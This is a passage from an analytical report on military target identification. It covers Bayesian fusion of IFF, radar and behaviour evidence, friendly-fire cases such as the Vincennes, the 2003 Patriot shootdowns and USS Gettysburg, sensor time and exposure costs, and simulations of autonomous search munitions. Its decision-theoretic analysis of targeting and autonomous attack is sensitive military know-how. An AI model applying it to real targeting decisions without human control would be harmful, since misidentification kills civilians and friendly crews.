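Crews often use a wide-area sensor to direct a narrower one, as in the alert/confirm cueing described earlier. For example, one kind of airborne radar detects moving vehicles over a large area from the change their motion causes in the echo's frequency. It measures where a vehicle is and how fast it is moving towards or away from the radar, and an operator or a computer then points a camera at it. A vehicle disappears from this radar's picture when it stops, so its disappearance doesn't mean that it has left.

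The second sensor has to find the same object as the first. A camera with a two-degree field of view sees a strip about 700 metres wide at a range of 20 kilometres. If it points at the place where the radar last detected a vehicle, a vehicle crossing the view at 15 metres a second leaves the picture after about 23 seconds. Predicting the vehicle's movement gives the camera more time, but the prediction can fail if the vehicle turns at a junction. The camera may then find a different vehicle and identify it correctly, and the system will attach the result to the wrong track.

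Passive receivers can also cue radars. Peri describes a simulation at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory of a network linking two cruisers, an aircraft carrier and a surveillance aircraft. Each receiver measured only the direction of a transmission, but the system combined directions from several platforms to form accurate tracks before the radars detected the targets. It also matched many intercepted transmissions to existing radar tracks.

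Peri's project used the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), a US Navy network that combines measurements from several ships and aircraft into a single track for each object. If a hill hides an aircraft from one ship, that ship can still follow it using another ship's measurements. In the project, the network would share evidence about identity in the same way.

Other data links share conclusions instead of measurements. Bodenmüller notes that on Link 16, the main tactical data link between Western ships and aircraft, participants exchange their final identifications. A ship that receives the label "hostile" cannot tell whether it was based on a pilot's clear view of the markings or on a single unanswered query.

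Shared labels can also lead a ship to count evidence twice. Suppose ship A has evidence that favours "hostile" by 4 to 1 and sends that label to ship B. Ship B has no evidence of its own but adopts the label and sends it back. If ship A treats this as independent confirmation of the same strength, it multiplies the odds by 4 again and reaches 16 to 1, although neither ship has gathered new evidence. Bodenmüller prefers that ships exchange the probabilities each sensor report supports, before anyone has interpreted them, along with the report's source, so that a receiving ship could recognise evidence it already had.

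### Combining reports under the NATO standard

NATO has a standard process for combining identity reports. Like Ralston's method, it uses a table of error rates for each source and a table of losses for each decision, but it can also combine reports from very different sources into a single answer.

As Bodenmüller sets it out, the process first assigns a report to a track. It then looks up how probable that report would be for each property the source can detect. For IFF, the relevant property is whether the aircraft has a working transponder with the right codes. It isn't whether the aircraft is friendly, since a friendly aircraft may have a broken one. A second table, the mapping matrix, connects these properties to the identities that the commander cares about. If D is the report, Oₖ a property and Bⱼ an identity, then

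P(D | Bⱼ) = Σₖ P(D | Oₖ) P(Oₖ | Bⱼ)

The process multiplies these results across all sources and applies Bayes' rule as before. The starting probabilities, which NATO calls the force mix ratio, represent how common commanders expect each kind of object to be in the area.

Suppose a ship detects an aircraft and gets no reply to its IFF query. In this invented example, 90 percent of friendly military aircraft have working transponders, and the ship misses the reply from a working one 5 percent of the time. It never receives a valid reply from anything else. The probability of silence from a friendly aircraft is then

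0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.145

while for enemy and civilian aircraft it is 1. The aircraft then dives towards the ship.

| | Friendly military | Enemy military | Civilian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Chance of no reply | 0.145 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability after no reply | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| Chance of such a dive | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Probability after both | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.11 |

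Based on its silence alone, the aircraft is most likely civilian. Only the dive makes it look hostile, raising the probability that it is hostile to 0.80. With the earlier losses of 100 for declaring a non-hostile aircraft hostile and 30 for missing a hostile one, the threshold for declaring it hostile is 0.77, so the system would recommend "hostile".

That recommendation holds only if the transponder query worked. If the ship's IFF receiver has failed, silence is equally probable for every aircraft and should not change the belief. The dive then gives a probability of only 0.51 that the aircraft is hostile and 0.42 that it is friendly, so the system should not declare. The standard allows for this with different tables for different conditions, such as jamming, but somebody has to know about the fault to choose the right one.

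The multiplication also assumes that the reports are independent of each other once the aircraft's identity is given. This would be wrong if damage to a friendly aircraft both disabled its transponder and made the aircraft approach strangely. Suppose 60 percent of friendly aircraft with broken transponders make such a dive, while the rate for all friendly aircraft remains 10 percent. The probability that the aircraft is hostile then falls from 0.80 to 0.61, again below the threshold.

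After combining the reports, the process calculates the expected loss for each possible label, including "unknown", "assumed friend", "neutral", "suspect" and "hostile", and recommends the label with the lowest expected loss. Commanders can prepare separate loss tables for peace, for rising tension, or for an aircraft that enters the zone a ship may defend. If the ship in the example comes under attack and its commander raises the loss for missing a hostile aircraft from 30 to 100, the threshold falls to 0.50. The system would then recommend "hostile" on the same evidence, even after allowing for the failed receiver.

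The process also alerts the operator when one source makes an identity very likely and another makes it very unlikely, or when the combined evidence conflicts sharply with the starting probabilities. Either conflict is a good reason to gather more evidence, preferably from a source that shares no equipment with the conflicting ones.

Dempster-Shafer theory is an alternative to Bayesian combination. If an intercepted radar could belong to any of three aircraft types, a Bayesian system with no other information divides the weight of that evidence equally among them. Dempster-Shafer theory assigns the weight to the three as a group until other evidence separates them. Peri compared the two in simulations with four target types and up to 20 measurements of a feature such as radio frequency. The Bayesian system generally did better, although it lost accuracy when its assumptions about the measurements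 were wrong. With a different assignment of weights, the two performed equally well when the assumptions were right, and Dempster-Shafer was slightly better when they were wrong. The accuracy of the tables therefore seems to matter at least as much as the choice of theory.

### Provoking a response

All the methods above except the transponder query depend on the target revealing something unprompted. The US defence research agency DARPA proposed a more active approach in Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy (URSA), a programme it launched in the late 2010s to help ground troops in cities distinguish hostile people from civilians before coming into contact with them. Drones and ground sensors would deliver a stimulus, such as a warning, and monitor how people responded.

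In DARPA's scenario, a sensor detects a person walking towards a military base away from the usual footpaths. A drone plays a warning through a loudspeaker, and the person runs into a building and leaves by another door. A second drone sets off a non-lethal flash-bang at a safe distance and gives a sterner warning. The person keeps walking towards the base, even when a third drone shines an eye-safe laser dot on them. The system then alerts a human supervisor and summarises what it did and how the person responded. The scenario shows how the system is meant to behave but includes no error rates.

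A person's response to a warning is useful evidence only if hostile people and civilians respond differently. Suppose one person in 1,000 near a base is a threat, and 80 percent of threats ignore a warning, compared with 5 percent of civilians. Someone who ignores the warning still has only a 1.6 percent chance of being a threat, because there are so many more civilians. A second warning adds little if the person is deaf or doesn't understand the language, since they will fail to respond for the same reason.

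The more basic objection is that provoking a response changes what the system observes. Once a drone has shouted a warning at someone walking towards a base, the system is judging his reaction to the drone rather than his reason for approaching. A frightened civilian may run, freeze or take cover much as an attacker would, and an attacker who knows about the method can walk away calmly and return later. Some stimuli are still useful, since somebody who turns back has at least moved away from the base. But the system would need error rates for each stimulus, measured on people who respond as local civilians and real attackers would. Volunteers in an exercise are a poor substitute because they know that nobody will shoot them.

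### Iran Air 655 and USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The cruiser's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. The flight lasted about seven minutes, and the cruiser's captain decided to fire less than four minutes after first hearing that the aircraft might be a threat.

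The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, used data recorded by the ship's own Aegis system. The data showed an aircraft climbing steadily inside a commercial airway and sending a civilian transponder code. But crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship, and one reported a military code associated with F-14s. Investigators concluded that an operator had probably left his IFF system pointed at the airport and picked up a reply from another aircraft there, an error of association like that of a tracker that confuses two vehicles at a crossroads.

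In other checks, the ship got no answer to its radio warnings and detected no F-14 radar. However, the airliner could not receive the warnings sent on the military distress frequency. The lack of a radar signal was weak evidence against a fighter, because an F-14 can fly with its radar off.

The radar worked and had already observed the airliner many times. The crew needed to read the altitude again and repeat the IFF query with the system pointed at the right place. If the aircraft in the numerical example had been climbing along an airway, and the probability of that behaviour was 0.05 for a friendly aircraft, 0.02 for a hostile one and 0.60 for a civilian one, the probability that it was civilian would have been 0.98 instead of 0.11. The crew failed mainly in how they read the evidence and reported it to the captain. Fogarty's investigation suggested that stress and the expectation of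 an attack had led crew members to distort the data unconsciously. The large screens also contributed because they did not show altitude, and the Navy later recommended changing them.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because its flight path fitted general criteria for such missiles. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. The board thought the Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without the crew knowing. The battery also lacked the codes for another IFF mode, which might have provided a second check.

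The battery's crew had about one minute to decide. Much of their communications equipment had not arrived from the United States, so they were operating on their own and found it harder to ask their headquarters or compare their picture with anyone else's. The board judged that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. More observation with the same radar might therefore have saved the aircraft.

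The crew followed their rules for self-defence, and waiting would have been dangerous if the track had been a missile aimed at the battery. But the board criticised those rules, the broad classification criteria, and training that focused on general threats instead of recognising false alarms. The failure began with a broken transponder and missing equipment. Under the procedure, a roughly matching flight path and no transponder reply were then sufficient evidence.

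Ten days later, another Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misidentified as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005 and criticised its unreliable IFF, its weak links to the wider air picture and its heavy reliance on automatic operation. It added that with tens of thousands of friendly flights and dozens of batteries, even a very small error rate per observation could cause several friendly-fire incidents.

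### USS Gettysburg and the Super Hornets

The cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets over the Red Sea on the night of 21 to 22 December 2024. The jets were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman after strikes on the Houthis, a Yemeni armed movement that had attacked the ships with drones and missiles that night. The first missile hit a jet, whose two crew ejected and survived. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another. Gettysburg's crew believed they were shooting at anti-ship cruise missiles.

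Several sources of evidence had failed together before the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the Navy's investigation on intermittent IFF faults and repeated losses of Link 16. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. The surveillance aircraft overhead also had radar trouble.

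The operators on duty did not know that the IFF system wasn't working. The Washington Times (2025) reports that they had taken over in a shift change while the jets were returning. They therefore had no reason to discount the missing replies. In the numerical example, the same error raised the probability of "hostile" from 0.51 to 0.80. Their starting assumption was also wrong. *Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025) reports that observers on the cruiser thought all friendly aircraft had already landed, and that the two jets were labelled "unknown" instead of "friendly".

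Eyer's essay, which appeared before the Navy released its findings, gives a more detailed but unconfirmed account. In his version, one operator did receive a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet. The ship then reduced its radar coverage for the helicopter, and when the radar detected the jet again, an operator labelled it an incoming missile. Another operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button, and the message got stuck in the ship's computers. Somebody on the carrier also radioed that the aircraft was friendly, but not forcefully enough to be heard. If Eyer is right, the ship had collected enough evidence to identify the jet, but it did not stay attached to the track or reach the captain.

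The official finding is consistent with this. The War Zone reports that the investigation concluded the captain was wrong to fire, given everything he could have known at the time. It held him responsible but also blamed the equipment and the performance of other crew and commanders. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) emphasises too little joint training, a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group. Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the incident.

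Another IFF query from the same ship might well have gone unanswered too. A query from another ship might also have failed, as a Navy officer told The War Zone that the IFF problem affected ships "across the board", not just cruisers. A voice call to the carrier where the jets were about to land would have been the better check, because it would have bypassed both the IFF system and the data link.

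There was little time to gather more evidence once the firing began. Both launches came between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Greenwich time, according to Air Force Times. Somebody soon called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but the strike group's watch officer did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. The cruiser had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it. The best opportunities to gather more evidence came earlier. Link 16 came back just after 9 p.m. after being down for about three hours, which left more than two hours before the launches to check which aircraft were still flying.

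The failure therefore involved the sensors, the link, the procedures and the interpretation of the evidence. The Navy has since spent over $55 million correcting Aegis faults and started 15 training initiatives.

### Two cases from 2026

Investigators have published much less about two more recent incidents. On 1 March 2026, US time, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait during the war with Iran, and all six crew survived. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences but did not say what caused the friendly fire.

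Early reports disagreed about who had fired. The Aviationist described claims that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 was involved, while New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* reported a general view that a Patriot battery was responsible. Who fired affects what further evidence was available, because a fighter pilot may be able to fly closer and look at the aircraft, whereas a Patriot crew has to rely on radar, IFF and reports from others.

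On 4 December 2026, a US F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz after its pilot ejected. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports CENTCOM's preliminary finding that another US aircraft had targeted it by mistake. The finding does not establish whether the other crew had time for another check or misread one they had already made.

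## What does another look cost in time, exposure and other work?

Another check is useful only if its result arrives before somebody has to decide. While the sensor is looking, it may reveal the observer and can't do other work. The value-of-information rule compares the benefit of a look with a single figure for its drawbacks, but those drawbacks have several sources and can change within seconds.

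### Where the time goes

The delay from another look is the time the system takes to choose the observation, wait for a sensor to become free, point or move it, collect the data, process them, and match the result to the right object.

Suppose the drone at the hedge chooses a new viewpoint in 0.07 seconds, the time Park and Shin's sonar planner needed. It then spends 30 seconds finishing another task and 79 seconds flying a half-circle with a one-kilometre radius at 40 metres a second. Filming takes two seconds, recognition half a second, and checking that this is the same vehicle five seconds. The total is 117 seconds, and choosing the viewpoint takes less than a thousandth of it. Even the 18 seconds that Siahkali and colleagues' planner needed for a single plan would be less than a sixth of the total.

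Computing time matters more for a radar that steers its beam electronically. Such a radar can point at a new object in well under a millisecond, and a classification look in Bell and colleagues' simulation lasted at most 5 milliseconds. If choosing each look took 70 milliseconds, it would take far longer than the look itself. The radar therefore needs a very simple rule for choosing looks, or it has to plan later looks while taking the current one.

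For most other sensors, moving and collecting take up most of the time. The figures below are rough estimates for typical equipment.

| Observation | Main source of delay | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Another radar dwell on an object in view | Collecting echoes | 1 to 100 milliseconds |
| Turning a camera to a new object | Turning and steadying | 1 to 5 seconds |
| Detailed radar image from an aircraft | Flying far enough | 3 to 30 seconds |
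| Second pass by a drone | Turning or flying round | 30 seconds to several minutes |
| Second pass by one imaging satellite | Waiting for the orbit | Half a day to several days |

The time a radar must keep its beam on an object, called the dwell, depends on what it has to measure. To separate two speeds that differ by Δv, a radar with wavelength λ needs a dwell of about λ/(2Δv). At a wavelength of 3 centimetres, it takes 10 milliseconds to separate speeds 1.5 metres a second apart and 100 milliseconds to separate speeds 0.15 metres a second apart.

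Airborne radars make images by combining echoes from along their flight path. To show details of size δ at range R with wavelength λ, the aircraft has to fly about λR/(2δ) across the radar's line of sight. At 20 kilometres and a 3-centimetre wavelength, one-metre detail takes 300 metres of flight and 30-centimetre detail takes a kilometre, or ten seconds at 100 metres a second. A vehicle that moves during those ten seconds will smear the image.

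The time for a drone's second pass depends on how tightly it can turn. *Cooperative Behavior Schemes for Improving the Effectiveness of Autonomous Wide Area Search* (Gillen, 2001), a US Air Force Institute of Technology thesis, describes a small flying weapon that searches for its own targets. It flies at 100 metres a second and can turn at about twice the acceleration of gravity. At that speed (v) and acceleration (a), a full circle back to the same point takes 2πv/a, or 32 seconds. A larger drone flying at 50 metres a second and watching from five kilometres away would need about five minutes to reach the far side of its target.

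An imaging satellite 500 kilometres up circles the Earth in about 95 minutes, but the Earth turns beneath it, so its next pass over the equator is some 2,600 kilometres further west, usually too far away for a useful picture. A large group of satellites can shorten the wait for another look to hours or less, although cloud may still block an ordinary camera.

The wait for a free sensor is harder to predict. Suppose one camera receives 50 requests an hour at random times, and each takes a minute. Standard queueing theory gives an average wait of 2.5 minutes. If one object in ten needs a second look, requests rise to 55 an hour and the average wait rises to 5.5 minutes. A 10% increase in requests more than doubles the wait because the camera has so little spare time to clear a backlog.

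Delay also makes matching harder. Gillen gives the example of a missile launcher that drives away after firing. Since it can go in any direction, the area that might contain it grows with the square of the time since the last sighting. If it drives at 15 metres a second, that area reaches 25 square kilometres after about three minutes and 100 after about six.

### How quickly a look loses its value

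In the earlier cost example, a look that was right 90 percent of the time reduced the expected cost of mistakes from 21 to 5.1, so it was worth 15.9. That assumed the report would arrive in time. If the probability that it arrives in time is s, and a late report is useless, the look is worth only 15.9 × s.

Suppose that each minute of waiting costs 3 in exposure and neglected work. If the object stays put, the look is worth taking as long as it takes less than 15.9/3, or 5.3 minutes. Now suppose there is a chance that the object will leave, and that the probability of finding it still there halves every five minutes. The break-even delay t then satisfies

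15.9 × 2^(−t/5) = 3t

which gives about 3.3 minutes.

In this example, the object's departure only removes the benefit of looking. The system would have withheld its declaration anyway, so losing the object leaves it no worse off than if it had decided at once. That changes if the evidence is already strong enough to declare. Suppose the probability of hostile is 0.90 instead of 0.70. Declaring now has an expected cost of 10, and a look in time would reduce it to 3.7. If the object leaves first, however, the system has missed a probable enemy, at an expected cost of 27. The look is worth taking only if

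3.7s + 27(1 − s) < 10

so the chance of losing the object has to be below 27 percent. With the same rate of departure, the system reaches that point after 2.3 minutes, even if waiting costs nothing else.

These calculations assume that hostile and harmless objects are equally likely to leave. If they aren't, an object's staying is evidence of which kind it is, provided that the system keeps it in view. For example, if half of all hostile vehicles hide within five minutes and no civilian ones do, a vehicle's probability of being hostile falls from 0.70 to 0.54 when it is still there after five minutes.

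The deadline is sharper when the object is approaching. Suppose an unknown aircraft is 60 kilometres from a ship, is flying towards it at 250 metres a second, and may carry a missile with a range of 30 kilometres. The aircraft could fire in 120 seconds. If the ship's missile takes 40 seconds to reach it, the crew has 80 seconds to decide. Another look keeps nearly all its value until that deadline, then loses most of it. A fighter 50 kilometres beyond the aircraft, chasing it with a speed advantage of 100 metres a second, would need more than eight minutes to catch up and inspect it. Even a fighter meeting it head-on from the same distance, at a closing speed of 550 metres a second, would take 91 seconds, 11 seconds too long. Crews therefore have to order slow checks before they know whether they will need them.

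Berman's (2006) thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *Modeling Cognitive and Tactical Aspects in Hunter-Killer Missions*, examined this conflict for an armed drone whose operator inspects a list of suspicious sites. Other sensors supply the list, which goes out of date as targets flee or hide. The mission planner sets a time limit for classifying the object at each site. A longer limit should reduce mistakes, but the operator can then inspect fewer sites while the list is still useful. In Berman's model, accuracy rises with viewing time but gradually levels off, so extra seconds at one site eventually gain less than they would at the next.

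The planner also has to tell the operator whether to attack or move on if time runs out without a classification. This default decision may matter more than the length of the time limit.

### What a look gives away

Radars, laser rangefinders and transponder queries send out energy that other people can detect. Ordinary and infrared cameras don't, but a drone sends out a radio signal when it transmits their pictures to an operator.

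A radar pulse is much stronger when it reaches an object than when its echo returns. If the object reflects like a surface of area σ at distance R, the ratio of the two strengths is roughly

4πR² / σ

For a vehicle with a radar cross-section (σ) of 10 square metres at 20 kilometres, the radar's signal is about 500 million times stronger at the vehicle than its echo is back at the radar. A receiver on the vehicle has some disadvantages, since the radar's frequency or pulse pattern may be unknown and the receiver's antenna is usually smaller than the radar's. Some radars also spread their energy over time and frequency to make detection harder. But doubling the distance makes the echo 16 times weaker and the signal at the vehicle only four times weaker, so greater distance favours the receiver on the vehicle.

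A warned crew might drive away, switch off their own transmitters, or pass the radar's direction to an air-defence unit. Taking fewer or shorter looks reduces the risk, but not necessarily in proportion. A single pulse may be enough to alert the crew, after which further pulses reveal little more. But if the enemy needs several bearings to locate the radar, the later pulses are more dangerous.

Moving closer brings a different risk. Suppose a distant view is right 80 percent of the time and a close one 90 percent. With the earlier losses and a starting probability of 0.70, the distant view is worth 10.8 and the close one 15.9. If losing the drone would cost 200, the extra 5.1 justifies going closer only if doing so adds less than 2.6 percentage points to the chance of losing it. The danger also depends on the answer. A bulldozer won't shoot at the drone, but if a hostile vehicle would shoot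 it down 5 percent of the time, the expected loss is 0.7 × 0.05 × 200 = 7, and the distant view is better. (Being shot at would at least help to identify the vehicle.)

People on the ground may also see or hear a drone. They may assume after one pass that it is on its way somewhere else, but a second pass suggests that it is watching them. Suppose that people who notice the drone up close hide the vehicle before it gets a usable image. If they never notice it at a distance, the close view is better only if they notice the drone less than 32 percent of the time. Milder reactions can also spoil the evidence, as with the warnings in DARPA's URSA scenario.

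### How research puts a price on looking

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Heuristic satisficing inferential decision making in human and robot active perception*, gave each use of a classification sensor an explicit cost. They suggest that it could stand for computing power, data storage or the need to stay hidden. Their planning software maximised

V = Σ (ω_B B − ω_D D − ω_J J)

where B is the information gained, D the distance travelled and J the cost of using the sensor. The three weights ω set how much each term counts.

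Chen and colleagues' 2023 preprint describes the experiment in more detail. Six people searched a virtual space 10 metres square that contained 30 objects, some of them "treasures". They could pay to reveal an object's features, first its shape, then its colour and texture. In one condition, they could afford only 30 of the 90 features. People who had to pay walked further for valuable information and bought less of it. Their earlier observations also affected more of their later choices, which suggests they planned further ahead.

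Under this limit, two versions of the planning software gained more information than the people did per metre and per feature acquired, travelled shorter distances, and classified objects better. In fog that cut visibility to about a metre, the people did better, because the planners often had no object in view to evaluate and struggled to move at all. People kept exploring with simple habits such as following walls, and software that copied those habits classified slightly more objects than the people did.

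For a military sensor, a limited number of looks is easier to plan for than exposure. This experiment counted every feature equally, wherever the person stood and whatever they had already done, and no opponent was listening. A measure of exposure would have to account for the sensor, the distance, the enemy's receivers and the looks already taken. Nobody knows most of those values during a mission, so a commander may find a hard limit on transmissions more useful than an exposure estimate that only looks precise.

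### Looks taken away from other objects

A sensor that looks at one object again delays its looks at the others, even if it doesn't move. *Sensor Management Method of Giving Priority to Confirmed Identified Targets* (2023) shows this with one sensor and two objects. The sensor takes one look a second and is right 87 percent of the time. The system stops looking at an object once one identity reaches a probability of 0.90.

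After the first look, one object is at 0.87 and the other at 0.50. Information gain sends the sensor to the more uncertain object, where another look should yield more information. After two seconds, both objects are at 0.87 and neither is confirmed. The study's method instead looks at the nearly confirmed object again and confirms it at two seconds. Both methods need four looks in total, but the average time to confirm an object is 3 seconds with the study's method and 3.5 with information gain.

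The new method also confirmed objects sooner on average, with about the same accuracy, in 1,000 random simulations for each of several settings with up to three sensors and ten objects. Faster confirmation helps if nobody can act on an identification until it passes the threshold. Early in the runs, however, the information-based methods were more accurate across all objects, including unconfirmed ones. They would suit a commander who uses provisional identifications, for example to decide where to send a patrol.

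Finishing the easy cases first can also leave the most dangerous object until last. The method has no term for danger, so a nearly identified truck takes priority over an aircraft that could be an airliner or a bomber. Schöpe and colleagues' threat-based method, described earlier, would probably put the aircraft first.

### Search munitions that help each other attack

Two theses from the Air Force Institute of Technology measured how much repeated visits reduce other work. Both simulated eight small flying munitions that search an area, recognise targets and attack without an operator. A munition destroys itself when it attacks, so a mistaken attack also ends that munition's search.

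Gillen studied cooperative attack, in which a munition reports a target and others may leave their search patterns to attack it too. The simulated area covered about 300 square kilometres and contained eight targets, two non-target vehicles, and scattered clutter that the software could mistake for targets. The munitions had 20 minutes to search. Gillen tuned the decision rule to each scenario and ran each scenario 200 times.

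| Targets | Chance that a hit destroys | Destroyed without cooperation | Destroyed with cooperation | Hits without cooperation | Hits with cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered | 0.5 | 2.70 | 2.81 | 6.08 | 6.52 |
| Clustered | 0.8 | 4.13 | 4.18 | 6.15 | 6.53 |
| Dispersed | 0.5 | 2.72 | 2.70 | 6.30 | 6.52 |
| Dispersed | 0.8 | 3.93 | 3.99 | 6.23 | 6.56 |

Cooperation always produced more hits but hardly changed the number of targets destroyed. Many of the extra hits fell on targets that other munitions had already destroyed. In the dispersed scenario with the weaker warhead, cooperating munitions destroyed slightly fewer targets, which Gillen attributes to the ground they left unsearched. When targets were clustered, a diverted munition had a fair chance of finding a new target nearby, so the diversion wasted less of its search.

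The tuned rules tended to favour cooperating late in the flight, when a munition had little left to search. Likewise, in Wang and colleagues' search model, the penalty for a long look fell as the mission went on.

A diverted munition had to recognise the target itself on arrival, which was a kind of second look. Gillen found that this could help when the software often missed real targets but rarely reported false ones. It did not compensate for frequent false alarms, because a mistaken report sent other munitions straight to the false target, and their software was prone to the same mistake.

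On Gillen's figures, a munition that circles for an extra pass gives up the chance to search 2.6 square kilometres of new ground, because the circle takes 32 seconds and the sensor sees a strip about 800 metres wide. With eight targets in 300 square kilometres, that ground would contain an average of 0.07 targets. An unnecessary attack halfway through the flight gives up a further 48 square kilometres of searching and about a 72 percent chance of meeting at least one target. The extra pass is therefore worthwhile if it prevents a false attack roughly one time in ten. This estimate ignores real targets that a second look might wrongly reject.

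### When checking twice destroyed fewer targets

Dunkel's *Investigation of Cooperative Behavior in Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (2002) compared three policies. With no cooperation, each munition attacked only what it had found itself. With cooperative attack, it could attack anything that any munition had reported. With cooperative classification, the group also had to make several passes over an object and reach a set level of confidence before any munition attacked.

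Dunkel varied the false target attack rate, which is the average density of false targets multiplied by the chance that a munition would attack one it encountered. That chance stayed at 20 percent. The table gives average results when each hit had a 50 percent chance of destroying its target.

| False target attack rate (per km²) | Targets destroyed: no cooperation | Targets destroyed: cooperative attack | Targets destroyed: cooperative classification | False attacks: no cooperation | False attacks: cooperative attack | False attacks: cooperative classification |
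|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.07 | 1.93 | 1.89 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.005 | 1.79 | 1.49 | 1.76 | 1.28 | 0.88 | 0.15 |
| 0.01 | 1.65 | 1.32 | 1.85 | 2.35 | 1.65 | 0.14 |
| 0.02 | 1.39 | 0 | 1.78 | 3.72 | 0 | 0.41 |

With no false targets, checking twice reduced the number of targets destroyed by 9 percent, because the munitions spent time confirming objects they could safely have attacked and so searched less ground. At a false-target rate of 0.005, the two policies performed about equally. At 0.02, nearly half of the munitions that didn't cooperate were wasted on false targets, and cooperative classification destroyed 28 percent more real targets.

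The small differences in targets destroyed deserve little weight, since that number varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.8 to 1. The fall in false attacks is much clearer. Cooperative attack shows zeros at the highest rate because Dunkel's tuning method, which balanced targets destroyed against false attacks, produced settings that stopped the munitions from attacking anything.

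Dunkel's first set of experiments had been less favourable to second looks. When each hit had an 80 percent chance of destroying its target and there were no false targets, munitions destroyed 1.24 targets with cooperative classification and 1.63 without it. At a false-target rate of 0.005, the figures were 1.23 and 2.53, and the two policies did equally well only at the highest rate. Dunkel blames the scoring, which rewarded hits even on targets that were already destroyed, so cooperating munitions crowded onto a few targets. That is plausible, but the revised results cover only the weaker warhead, so they don't establish how well checking twice would work with the stronger one.

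The simulation probably also overstates the benefit of second looks, because it draws each classification at random, regardless of viewing angle, and so leaves out the shared errors described earlier. A rock that looks like a tank from every side would pass both checks, and the second pass would use up search time without correcting the error.

All the targets also stood still, and every munition received every report. With moving targets, the group would have had to confirm that two passes showed the same object. Neighbouring search paths overlapped by half, which may have made second looks easier than for widely spaced drones.

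### The cost of deciding too soon

Dunkel's results can favor a different policy if a false attack is worse than a wasted munition. At the rate of 0.005, checking twice destroyed 0.03 fewer real targets and prevented 1.13 false attacks. Checking twice was therefore better if one false attack did at least 3 percent as much harm as destroying one target did good. Gillen lists buses and cargo trucks among the low-priority targets that a non-target may resemble. If the software mistook a crowded civilian bus for one of these targets, the harm would far exceed that threshold.

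Berman's model has a similar gap. It divides objects into valuable and worthless targets, and the worthless ones may be civilian vehicles, dummies, rocks or bushes. The model counts only the munitions and time wasted by attacking a worthless target, even when it is a vehicle with people inside. A planner who used such a model to tune the time limits would set them too short wherever civilians are present.

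Haste also affects how people use evidence they already have. In another of Chen and colleagues' experiments, people classified patterns on a screen by up to four cues. When they had two seconds to answer, the decision rule that best fitted their behaviour used all four cues. The best-fitting rule used three cues when they had 750 milliseconds and two when they had 500.

Using fewer cues isn't always worse. Chen and colleagues also tested simple rules on a public dataset of car ratings. Under moderate time pressure, rules that used only some of the six cues were more accurate than a standard classifier that used all six. But that classifier treats the cues as independent, so it may have counted overlapping evidence twice. The result is therefore a reason to combine evidence carefully rather than a general reason to gather less of it.

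Waiting is sometimes the greater danger. If the earlier object, with its 0.70 probability of being hostile, might be a missile aimed at the crew, missing it could cost 300 instead of 30. The best immediate decision would then be to declare it hostile, at an expected cost of 30. A look that is right 90 percent of the time would reduce the expected cost to 24 if it arrived in time, but raise it to 210 if it arrived too late. The look is therefore worth taking only if the chance of being late is below about 3 percent. The crew of the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado in 2003 believed they were in this position, although the British board thought that waiting would probably have corrected the error.

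A higher penalty for wrongly attacking has the opposite effect. The object with a 0.90 probability of being hostile had a break-even delay of 2.3 minutes. If it might be a crowded bus, and the penalty for mistakenly declaring it hostile is 1,000 instead of 100, the system needs a probability of 0.97 to declare and should withhold for now. Withholding has an expected loss of 27, which another look would reduce to 12.7 if completed before the vehicle drives away. If the vehicle leaves first, the expected loss stays at 27, so delay does no harm beyond exposure and neglected work. A drone that is out of reach and has nothing more urgent to do should therefore keep watching for as long as the vehicle stays.

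## How does another look compare with asking a human operator?

Taking another look uses a sensor's time, while asking an operator takes up that person's attention, which is often scarcer. The few direct studies of this choice mostly involve small drones that photograph objects one after another while one person judges the images.

### A machine that passes its unknowns to a person

*Mixed-Initiative Nested Classification by Optimal Thresholding* (Hyun, Faied and colleagues, 2011) models a team of one machine and one operator. The machine measures one property of each object, and the measurements for threats and friends follow two overlapping bell curves. The machine labels an object a threat if its measurement is below one threshold and a friend if it is above a second, higher one. It passes everything in between to the operator, who must label each object a threat or a friend.

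The operator's workload W is the fraction of objects that the machine passes on. His accuracy depends on it:

accuracy = 0.5 + (4a − 2)(W − W²)

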